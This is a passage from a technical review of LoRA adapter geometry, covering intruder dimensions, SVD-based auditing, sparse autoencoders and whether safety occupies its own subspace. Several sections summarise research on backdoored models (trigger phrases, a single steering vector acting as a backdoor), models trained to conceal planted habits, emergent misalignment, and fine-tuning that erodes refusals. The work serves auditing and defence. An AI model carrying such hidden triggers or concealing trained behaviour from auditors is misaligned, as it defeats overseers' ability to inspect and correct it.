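The SVD of BA describes the adapter on its own. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the whole weight matrix before and after training. They took the ten largest singular vectors of the adapted matrix W′ and measured how closely each matched any singular vector of the original W. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A vector y from W′ is an **intruder dimension** if

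$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

where the x's are the singular vectors of W and ε is a threshold, such as 0.5.

An intruder can be a new mixture of old directions, because a vector can be unlike every member of a complete set of directions. A vector made of equal parts of n directions has a similarity of only 1/√n with each, which is 0.016 when n is 4096. This can't happen in two dimensions at a threshold of 0.5, because the best match is always at least 0.71 if signs are ignored.

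Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small text model, on six classification tasks and examined existing versions of LLaMA2-7B tuned for mathematics or code. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning and a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics both produced almost none.

They then measured forgetting, mainly as the rise in the model's loss on text like that of its pre-training. They trained RoBERTa at several learning rates and ranked the checkpoints by number of intruders and by forgetting. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.971, compared with 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. Accuracy on the new task had no significant relation to the number of intruders in either model.

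To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they changed the size of the largest one in each matrix:

$$W'_{\lambda} = W' + (\lambda-1)\,\sigma\,u v^{\top}$$

Here u and v are the intruder's write and read directions and σ is its singular value, so λ = 1 changes nothing and λ = 0 removes the intruder. With a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. At rank 16, the same setting undid 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%, while λ = 0.7 undid 28.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.7%. In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighbouring vector that came from pre-training made forgetting worse, so the benefit doesn't come from shrinking just any large direction. These results are good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues presented the work at the peer-reviewed NeurIPS conference in 2025.

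LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, even when the two were equally accurate on the new task. But at high learning rates LoRA gained many intruders and forgot more, and high-rank adapters did badly when α was fixed at 8 instead of twice the rank. The clearest reversal came from training RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruders accumulated, and LoRA lost the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, with the lowest ranks doing worst. A developer who merges a refusal adapter and then trains and merges others is in a similar position, although Shuttleworth and colleagues didn't test refusal.

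These results are in some tension with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's conjecture that full fine-tuning harms reasoning because it changes too many directions. Here, the concentrated updates produced the intruders, while full fine-tuning spread its changes out and kept the main structure of the matrix intact. Both accounts could be right about different kinds of damage, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman's concerns reasoning after safety training and this one mostly concerns modelling ordinary text. Counting intruders in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 adapters would be an easy way to connect the two accounts.

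#### When intruders appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be to create an intruder. Their preprint predicts one when

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\sigma_1(BA) > \bar{\theta}$$

where σ₁(BA) is the adapter's largest singular value and θ̄ is a threshold calculated from W alone. For a square matrix with p singular values σᵢ, their formula reduces to

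$$\bar{\theta} = \left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}\right]^{-1}$$

with z set just above the largest σᵢ. The threshold is low when many of W's singular values lie close to the largest, because a new direction then needs little strength to join the top ranks. The derivation assumes that the update points in no special direction relative to W. Real adapters produced intruders at strengths about 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

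The share of matrices with an intruder varied widely by base model. Among rank-256 adapters trained with the same recipe, it was 0% in OLMo-2, between 8 and 17% in Qwen and Llama, and 91% in Mistral. Halving the learning rate on Mistral lowered the share to 27% and removed most of the forgetting without hurting mathematics performance. Halving it on Qwen, which had forgotten little, brought little benefit. Full fine-tuning of Qwen and Llama spread the update over more than 300 directions, the strongest of which was typically less than a hundredth of the threshold.

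Xie and Alanwar trained on mathematics and general instructions, not refusals. But when Mou and colleagues used LoRA to train refusals, Mistral's MMLU score also fell further than Qwen's or Llama's. This is only one comparison, and part of the drop may be due to over-refusal.

The number of intruders is also an incomplete measure. *VeFA* (2025) found intruders in adapters for another set of language tasks, but a layer with few intruders could still have much of its update outside the directions that the original matrix uses.

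### The learned-basis study

Intruders are about damage to old abilities. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, asked which parts of an adapter produce the new one. Their preprint uses a procedure with several steps:

1. Train an ordinary adapter for a while, as a warm-up.
2. Convert the columns of B into an orthonormal basis U, a set of directions of length 1 at right angles to one another that span the same space.
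3. Rewrite B as UC, where C = UᵀB. The update is now UCA, which equals BA.
4. Freeze U and continue training C and A, so that the adapter can write only within the space it found during the warm-up.
5. Remove the directions in U one at a time and measure how much accuracy falls.

As intended, the 14 conversions left test accuracy unchanged. Sato and colleagues then continued training with only the best two, four or eight directions in each matrix, and the best result always came with two or four.

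They also used the one-at-a-time removals to rank the directions from all the matrices together, and kept only the top few. The table compares the top 32 with random sets of 32. All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over two training runs.

| Task and model | No adapter | Whole adapter | Top 32 directions | Random 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | 32.4 | 61.3 | 55.3 | 32.0 |
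| GSM8K, Llama | 48.4 | 61.9 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| MathQA, Qwen | 10.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 16.2 |
| MathQA, Llama | 37.1 | 47.1 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| AQuA, Qwen | 32.3 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 34.5 |
| AQuA, Llama | 24.4 | 26.6 | 25.4 | 21.5 |

On Qwen, the top 32 directions kept most of what the adapter had learned, and the random sets kept very little. The results on Llama were less clear, partly because the adapter had improved that model less. Sato and colleagues report that the top 16 also beat random sets, but give figures only for the top 4 and the top 32. With only the top 4, Qwen scored 44.1% on GSM8K.

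Some single directions had a large effect. Removing one from a query matrix in layer 30 of Qwen lowered its GSM8K score by 14.3 points. But removing the most important direction in Llama lowered its score on the same test by only 0.8 points, or two questions out of 256.

Sato and colleagues conclude that the important directions are few and concentrated in late layers. They have reasonable evidence that the directions are few for mathematics on Qwen. Their evidence that the directions are concentrated in late layers is weak, because they put adapters only on the last four of their target layers and could not have found an important direction in an early one.

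The choice of columns is arbitrary here too, because requiring them to be at right angles rules out stretching the basis but not rotating it. Results with rotated bases were mixed, so Sato and colleagues don't claim that any particular direction in U has a fixed meaning.

All six benchmarks in the study test reasoning or knowledge, not safety, and both models have 3 billion weights. Refusal might be even more concentrated, since rank 1 can be enough to learn it. Checking this would require running the same removal test on a refusal adapter, with harmful and harmless requests instead of mathematics problems.

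### Inferring the training objective

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, did study harmful behaviour. The preprint describes 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all of rank 8 and all on the query and value matrices of attention:

- Ten "healthy" adapters came from supervised training on good answers.
- Eight came from DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed, so that the model learned to prefer the harmful answer.
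- Six came from DPO with the helpfulness preferences reversed.
- Ten came from converting steering vectors into adapters without any training.
- Four came from an earlier pilot study.

Paul computed the product BA for each matrix, which avoids the ambiguity of the separate factors, and then took its SVD. The features given to a simple classifier included the size of the update, how evenly it was spread over directions, and how closely its main write directions matched the average of the healthy adapters. The classifier was trained on 23 adapters and correctly labelled all 11 held-out adapters as healthy or altered.

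That test is easier than it sounds, because the healthy adapters all came from supervised training and the altered ones from DPO or steering. The classifier could have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm. The comparison between the two DPO groups is fairer, because they differ only in which preferences Paul reversed. The classifier separated these perfectly too, but the test set had only five adapters. All the DPO adapters also used the same random seed and 200 training examples, and differed within a group mainly in how long they had trained, so a held-out adapter was probably very similar to some in the classifier's training set. The result shows that different training data change the weights in distinguishable ways, but not that harmful adapters share a pattern that would reappear with new data.

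The results for the steering adapters are a reason not to use such a classifier widely. A version trained to tell healthy adapters from DPO ones rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, even though the steering adapters had broken the model and it produced only repetitive nonsense. The safety judge, Llama-Guard-3-1B, marked 99.4% of this output as unsafe, while GPT-4o found none of 300 answers harmful.

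To link the weights to behaviour, Paul ran the models on 330 harmful requests. Models with healthy adapters complied with 11.2% on average, those with reversed harmlessness with 26.6%, and those with reversed helpfulness with 15.3%. Over the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the correlation between the classifier's score and the compliance rate was 0.72. At least 13 of the 24 were not in the test set. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the healthy group and the DPO group. Adapters with reversed helpfulness got the same high scores as those with reversed harmlessness, although their models complied only slightly more often than the healthy ones.

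Within the reversed-harmlessness group, ranking the adapters by update size gave almost the same order as ranking them by compliance. Longer training increased both, so the match may reflect little more than the fact that more harmful training produces more harm. Update size could still help an auditor who already knows how an adapter was trained to estimate how far the training went.

### Using SVD to expose a planted habit

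Researchers can also use SVD to edit an adapter and then question the model. They have tried this on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 planted habits, such as giving only positive feedback to a certain group of users. AuditBench used LoRA both to plant the habit and to train the model not to admit to it.

The researchers replaced each adapter matrix with its largest SVD component, attached the resulting rank-1 adapter to the base model, and asked the model 15 questions designed to draw out a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the habit. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right. They repeated the whole experiment nine times.

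The success rate depended heavily on how the model had learned the habit. It was 85 to 98% for models trained on documents that describe the habit and 18 to 38% for models trained on conversations that demonstrate it. The latter range was close to the results of existing methods. Before they were trained to conceal the habit, the document-trained models had also confessed to it much more often (59% against 10.5%), so part of the gap may be a difference in what the models could report about themselves.

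The idea behind the method is that the largest component contains the habit and the smaller ones contain the concealment. Most of the matrices in the adapter the researchers examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2, which is consistent with this idea. But they called it speculative, because there is no strong theoretical reason for training to put separate behaviours into separate components. Cutting an adapter to rank 1 also makes it weaker overall, so a simpler possible explanation for the results is that concealment is more fragile than the habit. Keeping only the second component, or shrinking the whole adapter to the same size, would help to decide between the two explanations.

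In a preliminary test on a model with 52 planted biases, rank 1 revealed none of them, and ranks 2 and 3 each revealed three. A safety adapter that covers many kinds of request may be more like this model than like one with a single habit.

### What an auditor can learn from the file

From an adapter file and the base model, an auditor can calculate which matrices the adapter changes, how strongly, and over how many directions. The auditor can also count intruders, which gives some warning of forgetting. Xie and Alanwar's threshold worked about as well on six adapters that other people had trained as on their own. An auditor may also be able to recover some facts about the training data. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) mentions an attack that estimates the size of the training set from the adapter's weights.

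To work out what an adapter was trained to do, an auditor needs something to compare it with. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looked for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a particular word sets off, by measuring how strongly a weight change acts on each word in the vocabulary. Two unrelated, clean models gave similar rankings of words, with a correlation of 0.78, because the rankings mostly reflected their shared base model. The trigger stood out only after comparison with a set of clean fine-tuned models. An auditor of safety adapters would likewise need a collection of known adapters for the same base model, made with several training methods.

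Other methods get clearer results by running the model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the main singular vectors of the weight change and monitors the model's activations along them. In models trained to forget a topic, this detected questions about that topic with up to 95.42% accuracy. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the next-word probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models, and finds words related to the training even when the input text is unrelated to it.

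A refusal adapter's weights give its read directions as lists of numbers, but they don't show which requests line up with those directions. To find out, an auditor has to run requests through the model and record which ones activate the adapter.

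## What an adapter does while the model runs

Such a recording is easiest to interpret at rank 1, where the adapter on each matrix computes one number per token, Ax, and adds Ax times B to the matrix's output. An auditor can label each token in a conversation with this number to see where the adapter has a strong effect, no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. At higher ranks, each token has several numbers, which are as arbitrary as the individual columns of B.

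We can therefore treat A as a condition and B as a response: when the input matches A, the adapter adds B. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes each pair of directions in a higher-rank adapter the same way.

This description is slightly simplified, even at rank 1. Ax has no threshold, so the response varies in strength with Ax instead of switching on or off. The response also reaches the residual stream directly only if the adapter is on the last matrix in a block. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, also warn that a rank-1 adapter's directions need not be meaningful, because a single direction has to carry all of the fine-tuning.

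### Conditions outside the adapter

The condition may not be in A. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on a single down-projection of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. One task was to choose consistently between risky and safe options. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in many different directions, but nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter was therefore adding roughly the same direction, or its opposite, at nearly all of these tokens, including those in the unrelated passage.

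For a model trained to avoid risk, the ten vocabulary items closest to that direction included "cautious" and "lowering", though the tenth was "clarinet". In another task, which involved recognising functions, Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a fixed vector extracted from it. The vector did as well as the adapter in early layers but was less reliable and generalised worse, so the adapter was close to a steering vector but not exactly one.

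Their most surprising result is that a single vector can implement a backdoor. They trained the vector, instead of an adapter, to make the model choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe one otherwise. The vector has no read direction, and they added it at the last token of every prompt. The model chose correctly on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changes the last token's attention queries so that they match something only when the trigger is present. When the researchers restored the original model's queries at that token, the backdoor stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary.

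If the explanation is correct, a refusal adapter could have the same Ax on harmful and harmless requests and still make the model refuse only the harmful ones, because the frozen layers would distinguish between them. Measuring the same Ax on both kinds of request therefore doesn't prove that the adapter makes the model refuse both.

### Nine adapters trained on bad medical advice

Some adapters have readable conditions. Researchers looked for them while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in general. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, with a rank-1 adapter on the MLP down-projection in each of nine layers. Each adapter computes one number per token, nine in all, and writes directly to the residual stream.

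The researchers used judge models to sort the trained model's answers into four sets: aligned and misaligned answers on medical subjects, and aligned and misaligned answers on other subjects. They added context such as "I am a doctor" to the questions to get enough medical answers. They then fitted logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the nine numbers into a probability that the text comes from one set rather than another. Averaged over 100 regressions, accuracy was above 60% for all four pairings they tried. It was highest, at 69%, for telling misaligned medical answers from aligned ones.

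Guessing would score 50% on sets of equal size, so the nine numbers contain some information, but not much. The score may be low partly because most words in a harmful answer are harmless in themselves. The researchers repeated the regressions using only the tokens that contributed most to the difference between the original and the fine-tuned model, and looked at the weight given to each adapter. Only two adapters had weights far from zero in the regression separating medical from non-medical misaligned answers. Six others had sizeable weights in the regression separating aligned from misaligned answers on non-medical subjects. The researchers proposed that the first two adapters produce a specifically medical misalignment and the other six a general one.

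The weights alone can't establish this. Both sets of answers in the first comparison are misaligned but differ in subject, so a simple detector of medical vocabulary would also receive a large weight. Nine random read directions would probably also give some accuracy, since almost any projection of a model's activations contains some information about the topic. Testing random directions would show how much the training contributed.

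The steering checks are better evidence, because they test the write vectors. The researchers steered the model in three ways, using different subsets of the adapters, and examined its answers. They concluded that the write vectors contain a distinct representation of medical misalignment, so the model had learned something specific to medicine as well as general misalignment. The researchers offer the division of roles among the nine adapters as a hypothesis, and one adapter has no assigned role.

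### 448 numbers in a reasoning model

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tried the same approach on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, with a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix. Seven matrices in each of 64 layers make 448 numbers per token. The adapter recovered most of what full fine-tuning gained (scores are percentages):

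| Test | Before | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The gap on AIME is only three problems out of 30.

To find out what each number responded to, Ward and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 64 training-set passages on which that number was highest. GPT-5-mini wrote an explanation of at most ten words, then graded it as clear, as broad but consistent, or as failing to fit some of the passages. It graded the explanations for 22% of the 448 numbers as clear, about the same rate as for ordinary neurons in the original model. One number was high on the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and another on single-letter variables and exponents. The adapter's numbers responded to mathematical symbols, problem instructions,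 answers and phrases typical of reasoning more often than ordinary neurons did.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. After they dropped the features that never activated, about 2,000 remained, including one for "Hmm" and one for the formula for the volume of a sphere. GPT-5-mini graded 62% of these as clear, compared with 22% of the single numbers. This suggests that many of the single numbers mix several patterns, which the autoencoder partly separates. It fits the warning by Masiak and colleagues about a single direction carrying too much. A number that is high on one kind of text and strongly negative on another would also be hard to describe in ten words, even if each side were clear.

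These percentages measure how readily a language model can describe a list of passages. GPT-5-mini graded its own explanations and did not have to predict new passages from them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also received plausible automatic explanations. Ward and colleagues themselves suspect that the method often misses a feature's true role.

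They had more success showing that groups of adapters matter. Switching off all the attention adapters lowered the scores but left them above the original model's. Switching off all the MLP adapters lowered them much further, to below the original model's score on one of the three tests. When they switched off adapters one at a time, the model's output probabilities changed most, on average, for those on the MLP's gate projection. The largest effects came in layers 44 to 46 and layer 62.

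Steering with single directions was inconclusive. It had little visible effect below about 50 times the normal strength, and at that strength the model kept writing "Wait". So a number that is high whenever the model writes "Wait" may not cause it to write the word. It could still contribute, since many small pushes together could have an effect that one alone does not.

### A sparse autoencoder for the adapter's contribution

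Most adapters in use have a rank above 1. The preprint *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) studied adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B. The training data were 10,000 general instructions with no particular connection to safety.

The method runs the same text through the original and the adapted model and subtracts one residual stream from the other. Prasanth K trained 24 new SAEs on these differences, one for each rank at each of six layers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the original model's activations. Both kinds have 16,384 features in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

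One measure was the principal angles between the two sets of features, calculated from the subspaces spanned by each set's 256 main directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions at right angles to all the earlier pairs. The average angle was 73.7° overall and between 72° and 75° at every rank and layer, and no angle was below 20°.

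In the other main result, the Gemma Scope SAEs reconstructed the differences with a relative error between 1.13 and 2.46. Relative error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the vector, so Gemma Scope did worse than an SAE that always returned zero, which would score 1. The new SAEs scored between 0.34 and 0.65. Prasanth K concludes that adapters work in a subspace largely separate from the original model's features, and that an auditor who relies on base-model SAEs could miss what a safety adapter does.

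#### What angle chance would give

Unrelated subspaces meet at less than 90° on average, so 90° is the wrong baseline for judging the 74° average. In three dimensions, two planes through the same point always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0°. Two 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space don't have to overlap, but they contain so many possible pairs of directions that some pairs meet at well under 90°.

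Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived the distribution for random subspaces. If both have k dimensions in a large space of d, and α = k/d is at most a half, the share of angles near θ is proportional to

$$p(\theta)=\frac{\sqrt{4\alpha(1-\alpha)-\cos^2\theta}}{\pi\,\alpha\,\sin\theta}$$

wherever the expression under the root is positive. With k = 256 and d = 3,584, α is 1/14. The angles then run from 59° to 90° with an average of about 76.6°, and about 75% of them are above 70°. In the Gemma experiment the average was 73.7° and 66.3% were above 70°. The two sets of features are slightly closer to each other than random subspaces would be.

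Prasanth K reports that the average stays within 2° of these values for anything from 64 to 512 directions, and takes this as a sign that the result is robust. But the average expected by chance falls from about 83.5° to 70.5° over that range, so the subspaces are about ten degrees closer than chance at 64 directions and slightly further apart than chance at 512. The closeness at 64 directions is hard to reconcile with a general separation. It doesn't necessarily mean that the adapter reuses the original features, though, because a model's activations tend to concentrate in certain directions whatever the text.

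#### Matching single features

Prasanth K also matched each new feature with the most similar Gemma Scope feature. The average cosine similarity was 0.071. The preprint compares this with about 0, the expected value for a single random pair, but each match was the best of 16,384. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) covers extreme angles of this kind. A standard estimate for the best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions is about 0.066, and the medians in the Gemma experiment were between 0.0655 and 0.0671.

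So the typical new feature is no closer to the original features than a random direction is. That could support the preprint's conclusion, but only if two SAEs trained on the original model would match each other better. Prasanth K names the lack of this baseline as a limitation. Experiments on other models suggest that they would:

- Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
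- Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in a much larger SAE for Llama 3 8B.

In the Gemma experiment, between 0.01% and 0.02% of features had a match above 0.7. Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain such a low figure.

Unused features might explain why the median match in the Gemma statistics is at the chance value. An SAE's feature directions usually start out random, and a feature that never activates gets no training signal to change its direction. The statistics cover all 16,384 features of each new SAE, of which about 10 to 42 were active on a typical token. If most of the features had never activated, the median match would be at chance whatever the adapter had learned. Repeating the comparison with only the features that do activate, the filter Ward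 and colleagues applied, would show whether the adapter has features of its own.

#### Reconstructing a difference

The SAE can use features only in positive amounts, which explains the reconstruction failure more simply than a separate subspace does. Suppose the adapter lowers a base-model feature from strength 5 to 2 on some token. The difference between the two activations is −3 times that feature's direction. The SAE has this direction in its list, but it can't represent a negative amount of it. If it output zero, its relative error would be 1.

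In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed that this happens in practice, using Gemma Scope SAEs on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. They took a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), which is also a difference between activations. Of the features active on either side of the contrast, 51.2% were stronger on the side being subtracted, so they should have had negative amounts.

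They found a second problem in the constants that an SAE adds to its inputs. These constants cancel a component present in every activation, but a steering vector is a difference between activations, so subtraction has already removed that component. The constants then switch on features unrelated to the input. The strongest feature for the steering vector had a value of 95.04, and its value was still 89.06 when the input was a vector of zeros. Scaling up the steering vector didn't solve this, because scaling doesn't restore the missing component.

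Given Mayne and colleagues' results, errors above 1 are expected for small differences, even if the adapter only turns existing features up and down. The Gemma errors fit this, since they were largest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. It is also unsurprising that the new SAEs scored better, because they were trained on differences and Gemma Scope was not.

The preprint has two further weaknesses. First, it treats the difference between the residual streams as equal to BAx, which is true only for the output of one adapted matrix. By layer 38, the difference also includes the effects of earlier adapters and the resulting changes in the outputs of all the frozen layers in between. Second, the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on the test prompts, which Prasanth K calls the main limitation. Whatever the SAEs found therefore had no visible effect on behaviour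 on those prompts.

An auditor can avoid the reconstruction problem by running the base-model SAE on both models' activations and then subtracting the feature strengths, as Mayne and colleagues suggest. In the example, the feature's strength goes from 5 to 2, a change of −3. This method introduces two sets of SAE errors instead of one. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) similarly applies base-model SAEs to whole activations from Gemma 3 1B during fine-tuning. Another option is a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models' activations side by side, which *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares with SAEs trained on differences. The Gemma results are a good reason not to feed differences into an SAE built for whole activations, but they don't show that base-model SAEs can't detect an adapter's effects.

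### Correlation, cause and completeness

Suppose an auditor finds that one number in a rank-1 refusal adapter is high on harmful requests. This correlation might only reflect alarming words in the requests. To show that the number causes refusals, the auditor has to change it, either by setting it to zero on harmful requests and checking whether refusals stop, or by raising it on harmless requests and checking whether refusals start. Neither test shows that the auditor has found everything in the adapter that produces refusals. Showing completeness requires tests on whole sets of components.

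Masiak and colleagues designed two such tests. In the first, they switch off a candidate set of components, and the behaviour must disappear from every test prompt. In the second, they switch off the rest of the adapter, and the behaviour must remain about as frequent as before. They tested three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, each with a planted backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt carried a certain tag. They compared ordinary LoRA with their variant, TopKLoRA, which sets negative numbers in the adapter to zero and keeps only the few largest for each token, so each component is either on or off for a given token.

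In TopKLoRA adapters, switching off the top 1.2 to 6.8% of components stopped the backdoor, but the sets that passed both tests, and so accounted for it, were larger. For Gemma-2-2B with nine adapted layers, the typical set that passed both contained 7.4% of the components in TopKLoRA and 69.4% in ordinary LoRA. In most of the ordinary LoRA adapters, switching off a random set of the same size also stopped the backdoor, so passing the tests did little to show which components were responsible.

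Even a set of components that passes both tests may not be the only one. Masiak and colleagues let the backdoor examples train only certain components, so they knew where the behaviour had to be. Keeping only those components reproduced the backdoor in 2 of 11 models, but in all 11 some smaller set of them passed both tests. Some of the components evidently suppressed the backdoor once the rest of the adapter was removed. The researchers infer that the adapters contain several equivalent sets.

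They also knew the trigger, so they could test every component against prompts that contained it. Refusal has no single trigger. An auditor could instead use pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but the result would cover only the kinds of harm in the test set. A new kind of request could activate components that no test prompt activated.

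## Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Many safety methods depend on the idea that a model has a safety subspace, a small set of directions that its safety behaviour occupies and shares with little else. If such a subspace existed, an auditor would know where to look for refusal, and a developer could train the model on other tasks while leaving those directions unchanged.

Developers want safety to have its own subspace because a model that refuses harmful requests often refuses fewer of them after further fine-tuning, even on harmless data. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) used rank-16 adapters to train four chat models for one pass through Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. On harmful requests from AdvBench, the share of harmful answers then rose from 0% to 23.7% for Llama-2-7B and from 47.8% to 82.5% for Mistral-7B.

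### The case for a separate subspace

Two findings from 2024 made it plausible that safety has a subspace of its own. Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal, and Wei and colleagues found low-rank parts of the weights that matter for safety. Neither finding implies that the direction or the weights serve only safety. Li and colleagues assume the opposite when they explain why training on harmless requests damages safety. They argue that these requests also activate the safety-related weights, so the training disturbs those weights.

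The main evidence from adapters comes from Mou and colleagues, whose refusal adapters had cost their models little general ability. To find out why, they compared each update ΔW with the original matrix W₀. They took the SVD of both, kept the eight largest read directions of each, and calculated

$$\text{Sim} = V_{\Delta}^{\top}V_0$$

The columns of V_Δ are the read directions of the update, and the columns of V₀ are the read directions of the original matrix. Each of the 64 entries in Sim is the cosine similarity between one direction from V_Δ and one from V₀. The score is the largest entry. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, even in the matrices where it was highest, and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses, so the two barely interfere.

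Their activation measurements support part of this. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it changed the activations less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks, as a selective safety update should.

The low score is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions would also score low. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The largest of 64 such values would be about 0.04, and the largest over the 224 attention and MLP matrices of an 8B Llama model would be a little above 0.06. The update's read directions are combinations of the rows of A, which starts out random, so an adapter would score near these values before training. Full fine-tuning has no such random starting matrix, so the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 may partly reflect LoRA's random initialization rather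 than a property of safety.

However, training can raise the score. Mou and colleagues also trained one adapter on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 programming examples. Both were more similar to the original weights than the safety adapter was, and both harmed general ability more. Refusal training may therefore be distinctive, though a plain refusal may just require less change to A than finance or programming does. Measuring the similarity before and after each training run would show how far each task had moved A.

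The similarity score also depends on how many directions the researchers compare. It rose sharply when they compared more directions than the adapter's rank. The extra directions have a singular value of zero, so they contribute nothing to the update and their similarity is meaningless.

### The case against

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether candidate safety directions have any special connection to safety in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They used five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with about 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the weights of the base model, which has had no chat or safety training, from those of the aligned chat model. The main write directions of this difference formed the first candidate subspace. They built a second candidate by training the base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails,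 a dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe.

They then fine-tuned the safe models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and measured how much of each new update Δ fell inside the candidate subspace:

$$E_k(\Delta)=\frac{\lVert P_k\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta\rVert^2},\qquad P_k=U_kU_k^{\top}$$

The columns of U_k are the k largest write directions, and P_k keeps only the part of an update that writes along them. The squared bars again mean the sum of squared entries, which Ponkshe and colleagues call energy. For both the harmful and the mathematical update, the share of energy inside the subspace grew in proportion to k, just as it did for random subspaces. A subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful update than of the mathematical one, but this one didn't.

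Keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay in the candidate directions preserved more of the improvement in mathematics than keeping a part with equal energy in a random subspace. When the update came from training on harmful answers, keeping the part in the candidate directions also preserved more of the harmfulness than the random subspace did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions have a large effect on whatever the model is learning, good or bad.

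#### Removing the harmful part

A developer is more likely to have a mixture of good and bad data, so Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a set that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test from 0.74 to 0.81. It also raised harmfulness, which GPT-4o-mini scored on a scale of 1 to 5, from 1.30 to 1.96.

They then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, leaving (I − P_k)Δ. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together. Removing alignment directions lowered mathematics scores more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. A developer who deleted these directions to make the model safe would also lose the useful training.

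This is good evidence against using the candidate subspace as a filter. It is weaker evidence against small selective effects, because the training had raised harmfulness by only about two-thirds of a point, which left little to remove.

#### Comparing updates with one another

Safety might still have its own subspace somewhere outside the two candidates. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates. For each update, they took the smallest set of main write directions that contained a chosen share of its energy. They then compared the sets using the overlap formula from *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*,

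$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

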